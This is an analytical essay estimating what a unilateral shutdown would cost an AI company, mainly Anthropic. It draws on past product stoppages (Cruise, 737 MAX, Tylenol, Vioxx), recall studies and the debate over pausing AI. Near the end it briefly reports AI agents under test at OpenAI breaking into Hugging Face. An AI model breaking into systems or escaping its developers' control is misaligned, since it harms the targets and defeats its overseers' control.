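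Cancellations came mostly in the second year. Contracts typically let an airline cancel without penalty once its aircraft is more than a year late, and by the spring of 2020 many MAX deliveries were that late. The pandemic then sharply reduced air travel. Customers cancelled about 650 Boeing aircraft in 2020, nearly all of them MAX. The pandemic hit Airbus's customers just as hard, but they cancelled only 115 aircraft. Much of the difference is probably due to the grounding, which let Boeing's customers cancel without penalty when they wanted to.

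Airbus's gain was slow but lasting. In 2019 it won 768 net orders, while Boeing's cancellations exceeded its new orders by 87. In October 2025 the A320 family overtook the 737 as the most-delivered jetliner in history. The grounding only partly explains this, since the A320 had been catching up for years and Boeing had further quality problems in 2024, when a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight.

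### Tylenol, and a drug that never came back

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in and around Chicago died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide, with a retail value of more than $100 million. Tylenol's share of the US market for over-the-counter painkillers fell from about 35% to about 8% within weeks, and a year later it was back at around 30%. Published accounts differ by a point or two on each of these market shares.

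Buyers could easily have switched to competing painkillers for good, but most came back to Tylenol. Investigators had concluded that the poison got into the bottles after they left the factory, so people had little reason to distrust Johnson & Johnson's manufacturing. The company had also warned the public quickly and offered to exchange capsules for Tylenol tablets, which stayed on sale.

About two months after the recall, the capsules returned to shops with three seals on every package to address the danger, which was tampering. The company also offered $2.50 coupons and sent its sales staff to persuade doctors. We can't tell how much the coupons contributed to the recovery, but discounts alone probably wouldn't have brought back people who still feared poisoning.

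Tylenol's market share recovered to five points below its pre-recall level. In a market of a little over $1 billion a year, those points were worth about $50 million to $60 million in annual sales, though Tylenol might have lost some of that to a rival's new product or advertising even without a recall.

Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, when its sales were $2.5 billion a year, after a study had linked long-term use to heart attacks and strokes. Merck's shares fell by about 27% that day, which cut the company's market value by roughly $27 billion, or more than ten years of Vioxx sales. Lost sales can't explain so large a fall, so investors must also have expected lawsuits. Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of them. New packaging couldn't have made Vioxx safe, because the danger came from the drug itself.

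### Studies of many recalls at once

Famous cases tend to be extreme, but economists have also run event studies on large numbers of ordinary recalls. Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985) found that when cars and medicines were recalled, shareholders lost much more than the direct costs, such as repairing or destroying the products. Later economists cite the estimated loss as twelve times the direct costs. Competitors' shareholders lost money too.

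Stephan's undergraduate thesis, *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (2018), reports that their car sample covered 63 recalls from 1975 to 1981, with an average abnormal stock return of −2.48% over the 11 days around each announcement.

The true loss may be a little larger than the measured one, because investors partly expect recalls. Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, explain the correction. If investors already give a recall a probability p, and it will cost them C, the share price falls by only the unexpected part when the news arrives:

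fall on announcement = (1 − p) × C

Jarrell and Peltzman took p to be 10%, so a measured fall of 2.48% would mean a full cost of about 2.76%.

Three years later, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, reanalysed the car recalls. The first study had included recalls so close together that the effects of one could distort the measurement of the next. They reclassified some data and removed the overlapping recalls, which left 29. The average abnormal return for these was −0.31%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only one recall had a significant effect on its maker's shares, and competitors' shares showed no significant effect.

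This weakens the 1985 result for cars, but 29 recalls are too few to rule out a moderate loss. If a car maker's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5% a day, the 11-day cumulative abnormal return, averaged across 29 recalls, has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. The data would therefore be consistent with a true loss of 1% or even 2%.

Larger studies have not settled whether recalls reduce share prices. Bromiley and Marcus examined 91 major car recalls that the press had not reported in advance and found that prices fell but rebounded after about a week. Lasting losses occurred mostly at Chrysler and in 1977–78, when the government enforced recalls vigorously. Stephan found no average effect across 201 recalls of more than 250,000 cars each from 1980 to 2016, possibly because investors had come to regard recalls as a normal cost of making cars. However, *Product Recalls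 and Security Prices* found significant losses across 1,460 US recalls of all kinds between 1990 and 2014.

It also found that competitors' shares briefly gained, the reverse of the 1985 finding. Competitors can gain when customers blame one maker, but lose when customers doubt the whole type of product. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, by Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, found that toy makers without any recalls also lost sales after a wave of toy recalls in 2007.

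These averages are close to a lower limit for a firm that switches off its main product. A car maker that recalls 300,000 cars repairs them and keeps selling new ones, but Cruise had no other service to sell while its robotaxis were suspended. Boeing still sold other aircraft but couldn't deliver any MAX jets.

### What separated recovery from exit

| Product | Length of the stop | Rivals' spare capacity | Cause | Who paid for the gap | Result |
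|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxis | Over 13 months, then for good | Small at Waymo, ample in ordinary taxis | Accident and misleading reports to regulators | GM, until December 2024 | Exit |
| 737 MAX | 20 months in the US | Almost none | Design fault, later corrected | Boeing | Return with fewer orders |
| Tylenol capsules | About two months | Ample | Tampering by an outsider | Johnson & Johnson | Most of the market share regained |
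| Vioxx | For good | Ample | Harm from the drug itself | Nobody | Exit |

Four cases cannot prove a rule, especially famous ones that differ in so many ways. They do show that the length of a stop does not decide the outcome by itself, since the 737 MAX was out of service for longer than Cruise's robotaxis and came back. A longer stop still adds to the damage. Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week to 150,000 while Cruise was stopped, and the long grounding of the 737 MAX gave airlines the right to cancel orders.

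Rivals' spare capacity determines how fast customers can leave. Airlines could not switch aircraft makers for years, whereas Tylenol lost three-quarters of its market share within weeks. Spare capacity is a weaker guide to whether customers return, since most of Tylenol's buyers came back even though they had many alternatives.

That depends more on the cause. Customers returned to Tylenol and the MAX after the companies fixed a specific problem and, in Boeing's case, regulators checked the repair. Cruise also repaired its software, but its main problem was that regulators no longer believed what it told them, which no update could fix. None of these four companies stopped voluntarily before an accident or a dispute with regulators. A company that does should find it easier to return than Cruise did.

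Above all, someone has to fund the company while its product is off the market. Boeing arranged a loan of nearly $14 billion in February 2020, before the pandemic had shut down air travel, because the 737 was its most important product and customers were still waiting for thousands of the aircraft. It could not have abandoned the MAX without giving up most of its airliner sales. GM could close Cruise, its robotaxi business, and remain one of the world's largest carmakers, and it expected to save more than $1 billion a year by doing so.

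## Estimating the cost of a larger shutdown by one firm

General Motors kept selling cars after it closed Cruise, but an AI company that switched off all its models would have no other business to support it. In its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic attributes "substantially all of our revenue" to AI, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

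No AI company has tried a unilateral shutdown, so we can only estimate what one would cost. Anthropic is the best company to use for this estimate because outsiders can now check its run rate against its accounts. It published its prospectus in October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

### The formula

The cost has three parts:

sales lost during the shutdown = run rate × share of revenue switched off × days ÷ 365

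sales lost afterwards = run rate × share of revenue switched off × share of customers who leave × share of those who never return × years they would have stayed

sales lost to late models = run rate × share of sales that depends on having the latest model × days of training lost ÷ 365

The last part applies only if the firm stops training as well as selling.

Sales lost during the shutdown are the easiest part of the cost to estimate. Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. Its revenue from July to September supports that figure. It was $16.96 billion, or about $67 billion over a full year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

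The Fable 5 suspension, which lasted 18 full days, is a natural yardstick for a short shutdown. With the 11.4% share of spending that Ramp found for Fable 5 in July, the formula gives three results:

- All models off for 18 days: $65 billion × 100% × 18 ÷ 365 ≈ $3.2 billion
- Only Fable 5 off for 18 days: $65 billion × 11.4% × 18 ÷ 365 ≈ $0.4 billion
- All models off for 180 days: $65 billion × 100% × 180 ÷ 365 ≈ $32 billion

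The $0.4 billion estimate is probably too high because many Fable 5 customers paid for Opus 4.8 instead. In a total shutdown, they would have no other Claude model to switch to, so Anthropic would lose nearly all of the $3.2 billion, about a fifth of its third-quarter revenue.

The $32 billion estimate is too low if sales would have kept growing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts the run rate at about $71 billion on 30 September and $81 billion a month later. Growth since July has averaged about 7.6% a month. At that pace, a 180-day shutdown starting at the end of July would have cost about $40 billion. That growth may not last, though. Anthropic's run rate rose by 14% in October, but Ramp's clients spent only 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens that month.

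### Lost sales and saved costs

A firm that loses sales may also save the cost of making them. Anthropic's costs were slightly higher than its revenue in the third quarter, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. If all those costs had stopped along with the models, a shutdown would have cost it nothing.

Most of Anthropic's costs would have continued during a shutdown. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft on cloud computing, "regardless of actual usage". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that another contract, for chips owned by its competitor SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month from December. Altogether, $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the 12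 months after 30 September, or about $35 billion per 180 days.

Anthropic owes these payments whether or not it switches its models off, so they don't add to the cost of a shutdown, and a shutdown would save it very little. It might recover some money by renting idle chips to other companies, and it would no longer owe the cloud companies a share of the sales they make for it. Lost revenue therefore overstates the loss somewhat, but it is a much better measure than lost profit.

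### Customers who don't come back

Nobody knows how many customers would leave permanently. One benchmark is Tylenol, which had regained about four-fifths of its lost market share a year after the poisonings.

The table assumes that customers who account for 30% of Anthropic's revenue would make another company their main supplier during an 18-day shutdown, and that customers who account for 80% would do so during a 180-day one. It also assumes that those who never return would otherwise have kept spending at the same rate for one more year. These percentages are illustrative.

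| Share of leavers who never return | 18 days: sales lost afterwards | 18 days: including the shutdown itself | 180 days: sales lost afterwards | 180 days: including the shutdown itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.0 billion | $5.2 billion | $5.2 billion | $37.3 billion |
| 20% | $3.9 billion | $7.1 billion | $10.4 billion | $42.5 billion |
| 50% | $9.8 billion | $13.0 billion | $26.0 billion | $58.1 billion |

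After a short shutdown, losing customers who never return can cost more than the days without sales. After a long one, the days without sales cost more in every row, although that would change if the lost customers would otherwise have stayed for several more years. If 20% of customers never returned and would otherwise have stayed for three more years instead of one, the 180-day shutdown would cost about $63 billion.

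One year is a guess, and low switching costs make it harder to refine. In May, Ramp called the cost of switching between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "minimal" and said it had never seen a software industry in which newcomers could overtake the leaders so fast. If so, more customers would leave during a shutdown, but each departure would cost the firm less because many of them would have left within a year or two anyway.

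Customers who stay tend to spend far more over time. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers Anthropic already had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Such growth can't safely be projected far ahead, but even if a lost customer's spending would only have doubled over the year, the loss would be about 1.4 times as large, or $15 billion instead of $10.4 billion in the middle row.

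The cost also depends heavily on a few large customers. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the nine months to September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. At a run rate of $65 billion, losing an average-sized customer among those five would cost about $3.3 billion a year, or roughly 18 days of sales. Most customers pay by usage, so a large one could cut its spending to almost nothing without cancelling.

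### Lost development time

If the firm also stops training, it will have only old models to sell when the shutdown ends. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. After 180 days without a release, every Claude model would be more than six months old. Anthropic wouldn't lose 80% of its sales, because some customers would keep buying the older models, but it would have to compete with rivals' newer products.

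The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives a rough idea of how far behind the firm would fall. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In September 2026 the leader was about 2 points ahead, or a little over seven weeks of progress at that rate. Leaders have also held the top spot for a median of about seven weeks.

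An 18-day stop in training would cut the firm's lead by about 0.7 points, or a third. A 180-day stop would set it back 6.9 points and leave it nearly 5 points behind, or about four months of progress. Epoch estimates that open models are also about four months behind the best closed ones, so the firm would return with models roughly as good as ones that are free to download or cheap to rent. According to Yeni Şafak, the Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

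The firm might catch up faster than this suggests, because repeating advances others have made is easier than making them first. But rivals might use their extra revenue to speed up their own progress.

Estimating the cost of the lost training time requires another guess. If a new flagship model raises sales by 10%, as assumed for OpenAI's pauses, an 18-day delay would cost $0.3 billion and a 180-day delay $3.2 billion. But the 10% figure is meant for a company that stays close to the leading firms. If half of Anthropic's sales depended on staying close, losing 180 days of training would cost about $16 billion.

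Adding the smaller figure to the middle row of the table gives about $46 billion for a 180-day shutdown that includes training, or 70% of a year's sales. Adding the larger figure gives $58 billion. Both totals count some losses twice, because some customers who would leave over an outdated model would already have left for good.

### Where the estimate breaks down

In the formula for sales lost during the shutdown, ten times the days means ten times the loss. Customers are unlikely to react in such steady proportion. Many would wait 18 days and hardly any would wait 180, but most might give up after three weeks or after three months, and no AI case shows even roughly when they would.

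The formula also omits compensation, which was the largest item in Boeing's estimate for the 737 MAX, and the loss of staff. De Freitas and Shazeer left Google because it wouldn't release their chatbot, and researchers with nothing to train might be just as ready to leave a company that had shut down. The formula also leaves out any harm the shutdown prevents, though preventing harm is presumably the reason for shutting down.

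The largest gap is between lost sales and lost market value. At its offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised to employees and others. That is more than 18 times its October run rate, so investors were paying mainly for growth they expected in later years. If a 180-day shutdown made them expect profits to be a tenth lower from then on, Anthropic would lose about $150 billion in market value, more than three times the $46 billion in lost sales. The figures differ because the sales estimate counts only about a year after the shutdown, while a share price reflects all the years to come.

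Anthropic could still afford to stop for six months. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected to receive about $79.4 billion from selling shares in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together, these would cover almost three years of its commitments at the coming year's level, not counting wages and other costs, though the commitments grow in later years. Lenders might lose patience before the money ran out. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a warning in the prospectus that even growth that is merely slower than expected could raise the risk of default.

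### Why the real cases may understate the cost

Companies are more likely to stop when stopping is cheap. Suppose a firm has good reason to pause ten times in a year. Five pauses would cost $0.1 billion each and the other five $5 billion each. If it makes only the cheap ones, outsiders will see an average cost of $0.1 billion, although the average for all ten would be about $2.6 billion.

Most of the AI cases fit this pattern. Google held back its chatbots while nobody else was selling one, Meta withdrew a free demo, and OpenAI halted training but kept its finished models on sale. Fable 5 is the important exception because the government chose the timing, but it acted three days after launch, when hardly anyone depended on the model.

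Customers also had something else to use during the June suspension, which had little visible effect on Anthropic's accounts. Revenue for that quarter was $11.6 billion, up from $4.73 billion in the quarter before, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Turning off every Claude model for the same 18 days would have removed about a fifth of the quarter's selling days.

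Several of the pauses were also announced as short or already over. When Google paused Gemini's images of people, it said it expected the pause to last a few weeks, and OpenAI announced its first training pause, which lasted two weeks, only after it had ended. People who expect a product back soon have little reason to look for another. A firm that shut down until it was sure its models were safe couldn't give a date, so its customers would have to decide right away whether to switch.

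The prospectus mentions the June suspension as a risk. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that similar government action could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever its outcome. This is weak evidence that the harm is large, because companies have good reason to list every conceivable risk, if only to protect themselves from lawsuits.

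### Why they may overstate it

Some of the losses in the real cases came from the fault that led to the shutdown. Alphabet's shares fell mainly because investors doubted Google's AI, and Cruise stayed off the road so long because it had misled regulators. A company that shut down as a precaution, before any accident, would avoid those losses. It might gain some trust, as Meta did with a few of Galactica's critics.

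Rivals might also be unable to take on all of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's sales are so large that serving those customers would take an enormous amount of computing power, which Pichai has described as scarce throughout the industry. Anthropic rents chips from a competitor. If it left all its rented chips idle, OpenAI and Google would have to serve its customers with their own chips, and some customers would have to wait, like the airlines that couldn't get an Airbus. If Anthropic rented the chips out to save money, it would help its rivals take its customers.

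It is unclear how scarce computing power now is. Kharazian found that the average price Ramp's clients paid per million tokens fell by 21% in October, which doesn't look like a severe shortage, although some of the fall probably came from customers choosing cheaper models.

Ramp's October figures imply that at least 64% of Anthropic's customers in its sample also paid OpenAI. These customers could move their work to ChatGPT within hours and come back just as easily, because they would have no reason to close their Claude accounts. Short interruptions don't seem to drive many businesses away. The share of Ramp's clients paying Anthropic rose by 3.8 percentage points in April, around the time that users were complaining of frequent outages.

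On balance, the real cases probably understate the cost of a total shutdown. Their losses were small largely because customers had another product from the same firm and expected the missing one to return. Neither would be true in a total shutdown with no end date. The reasons to doubt this mostly concern how many customers would return, but Anthropic would still lose $32 billion in sales from a 180-day shutdown even if all of them did.

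### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

AI companies say that a firm that stopped alone would lose its place in the field without making the world any safer.

According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic pledged in its 2023 safety policy never to train a more capable model unless it could first guarantee adequate safety measures, even if that meant stopping alone. Anthropic removed the pledge in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the company replaced it with safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding, regular risk reports and, in certain cases, reviews by outside experts. Some safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make "unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead".

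That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. On Epoch's index, even the leader was only about seven weeks ahead in September, so Anthropic would rarely have to pause under such a rule.

Since then the company has argued for a joint pause with its competitors. In June it published a report, *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company would pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. Fudan University describes the proposal as a way for the leading laboratories to slow down or pause training together and gain time for safety research.

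On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing down AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists criticisms of the statement, including that the industry was asking the government to stop work the companies could stop themselves.

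In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the evaluators. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would take the other steps only together with the industry. He also thought it was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay real costs for safety.

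On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei went further and promised to pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems were safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure. That promise is hard to reconcile with a policy that the company changed because competitors were moving ahead, unless the necessary time is short or rivals also wait.

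### The case that firms overstate the cost

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued against treating a slowdown as hopeless in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She wrote that people who think about AI risk tend to treat every force that isn't zero as infinitely strong. By that reasoning, a delay that can't last forever is worth nothing, and no finite cost can outweigh the money to be made from AI. Grace suspected this was a bad mental habit, since real forces usually have a definite size, but conceded that she might be being unfair.

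Grace's evidence is a list of technologies that developed much more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed some 500,000 people a year. Other examples include nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. Progress can also be slow when nobody is trying to prevent it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She concluded that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they face are "feebler than commonly thought".

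Grace also listed objections she had heard, including that a slowdown would mostly hold back the most careful companies and so hand the lead to reckless ones or to other countries. She questioned this comparison with an arms race in a later article, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023). In a normal race one side can win, but with AI the eventual winner may be the AI itself. If so, coming first does not benefit a company, and it loses much less than it thinks by being overtaken.

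### Both sides against the numbers

For short stops, the estimate supports Grace's view. If a company halted training for seven weeks and used up a lead like the one in September, it would lose about $0.9 billion in later sales, again assuming that a new flagship adds 10%. That is 1.4% of a year's sales at Anthropic's July run rate. Even 18 days with every model off would cost about $7 billion in the middle case, which a company with more than $130 billion in cash can pay. Anthropic's shareholders couldn't prevent such a stop, because the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

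The companies' case against stopping is stronger for long stops. After 180 days without sales or training, a firm would have lost most of a year's revenue and fallen back to the level of open models. It would probably survive, but it would no longer be at the frontier, so its choices would have less influence on how safe the most advanced AI is.

Most of Grace's historical examples involved a whole field. Regulators or public opinion held back every company that wanted to test a vaccine or build a reactor, so none lost customers to a rival that carried on. The examples are good evidence that societies can slow a technology down, but much weaker evidence about what a shutdown would cost one company acting alone.

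The claim that stopping alone brings no gain in safety needs a separate test, since it holds only if the company's risk moves to its competitors along with its customers. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster, which makes about 9.6% overall. If one of them shuts down and the others carry on as before, the total falls to 7.8%. If the other four take over its customers and their risk grows in proportion, to 2.5% each, the total is back at 9.6%.

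When one firm pauses a product, some dangers probably move to its competitors. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can use another company's model. Other dangers don't move. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were under test at OpenAI, and if OpenAI had paused earlier, no competitor's customer would have released them. A firm can reduce this kind of risk by itself, and a pause of a few weeks may be enough, as OpenAI's search for escape routes in September suggests.

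The argument about rivals is most convincing when the danger comes from more capable models that any of several companies could build. If one company stops, the others build them a little later, or perhaps sooner if they gain its customers and revenue. The company that stopped may also have been one of the more careful. Memorandum adds that a firm that falls behind loses customers and talent, and eventually the ability to do the safety research it stopped for.

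It is less clear how much a joint shutdown would save. If all AI companies switched off their models for 180 days, Anthropic would not lose customers to rivals or fall behind them, but its cost would drop only from about $46 billion to the $32 billion of sales lost during the shutdown, less any sales that customers had merely postponed. Most of the cost of pausing training alone comes from rivals who carry on. Amodei's case for acting together is therefore much stronger for pausing the training of new models than for switching off those already on sale.
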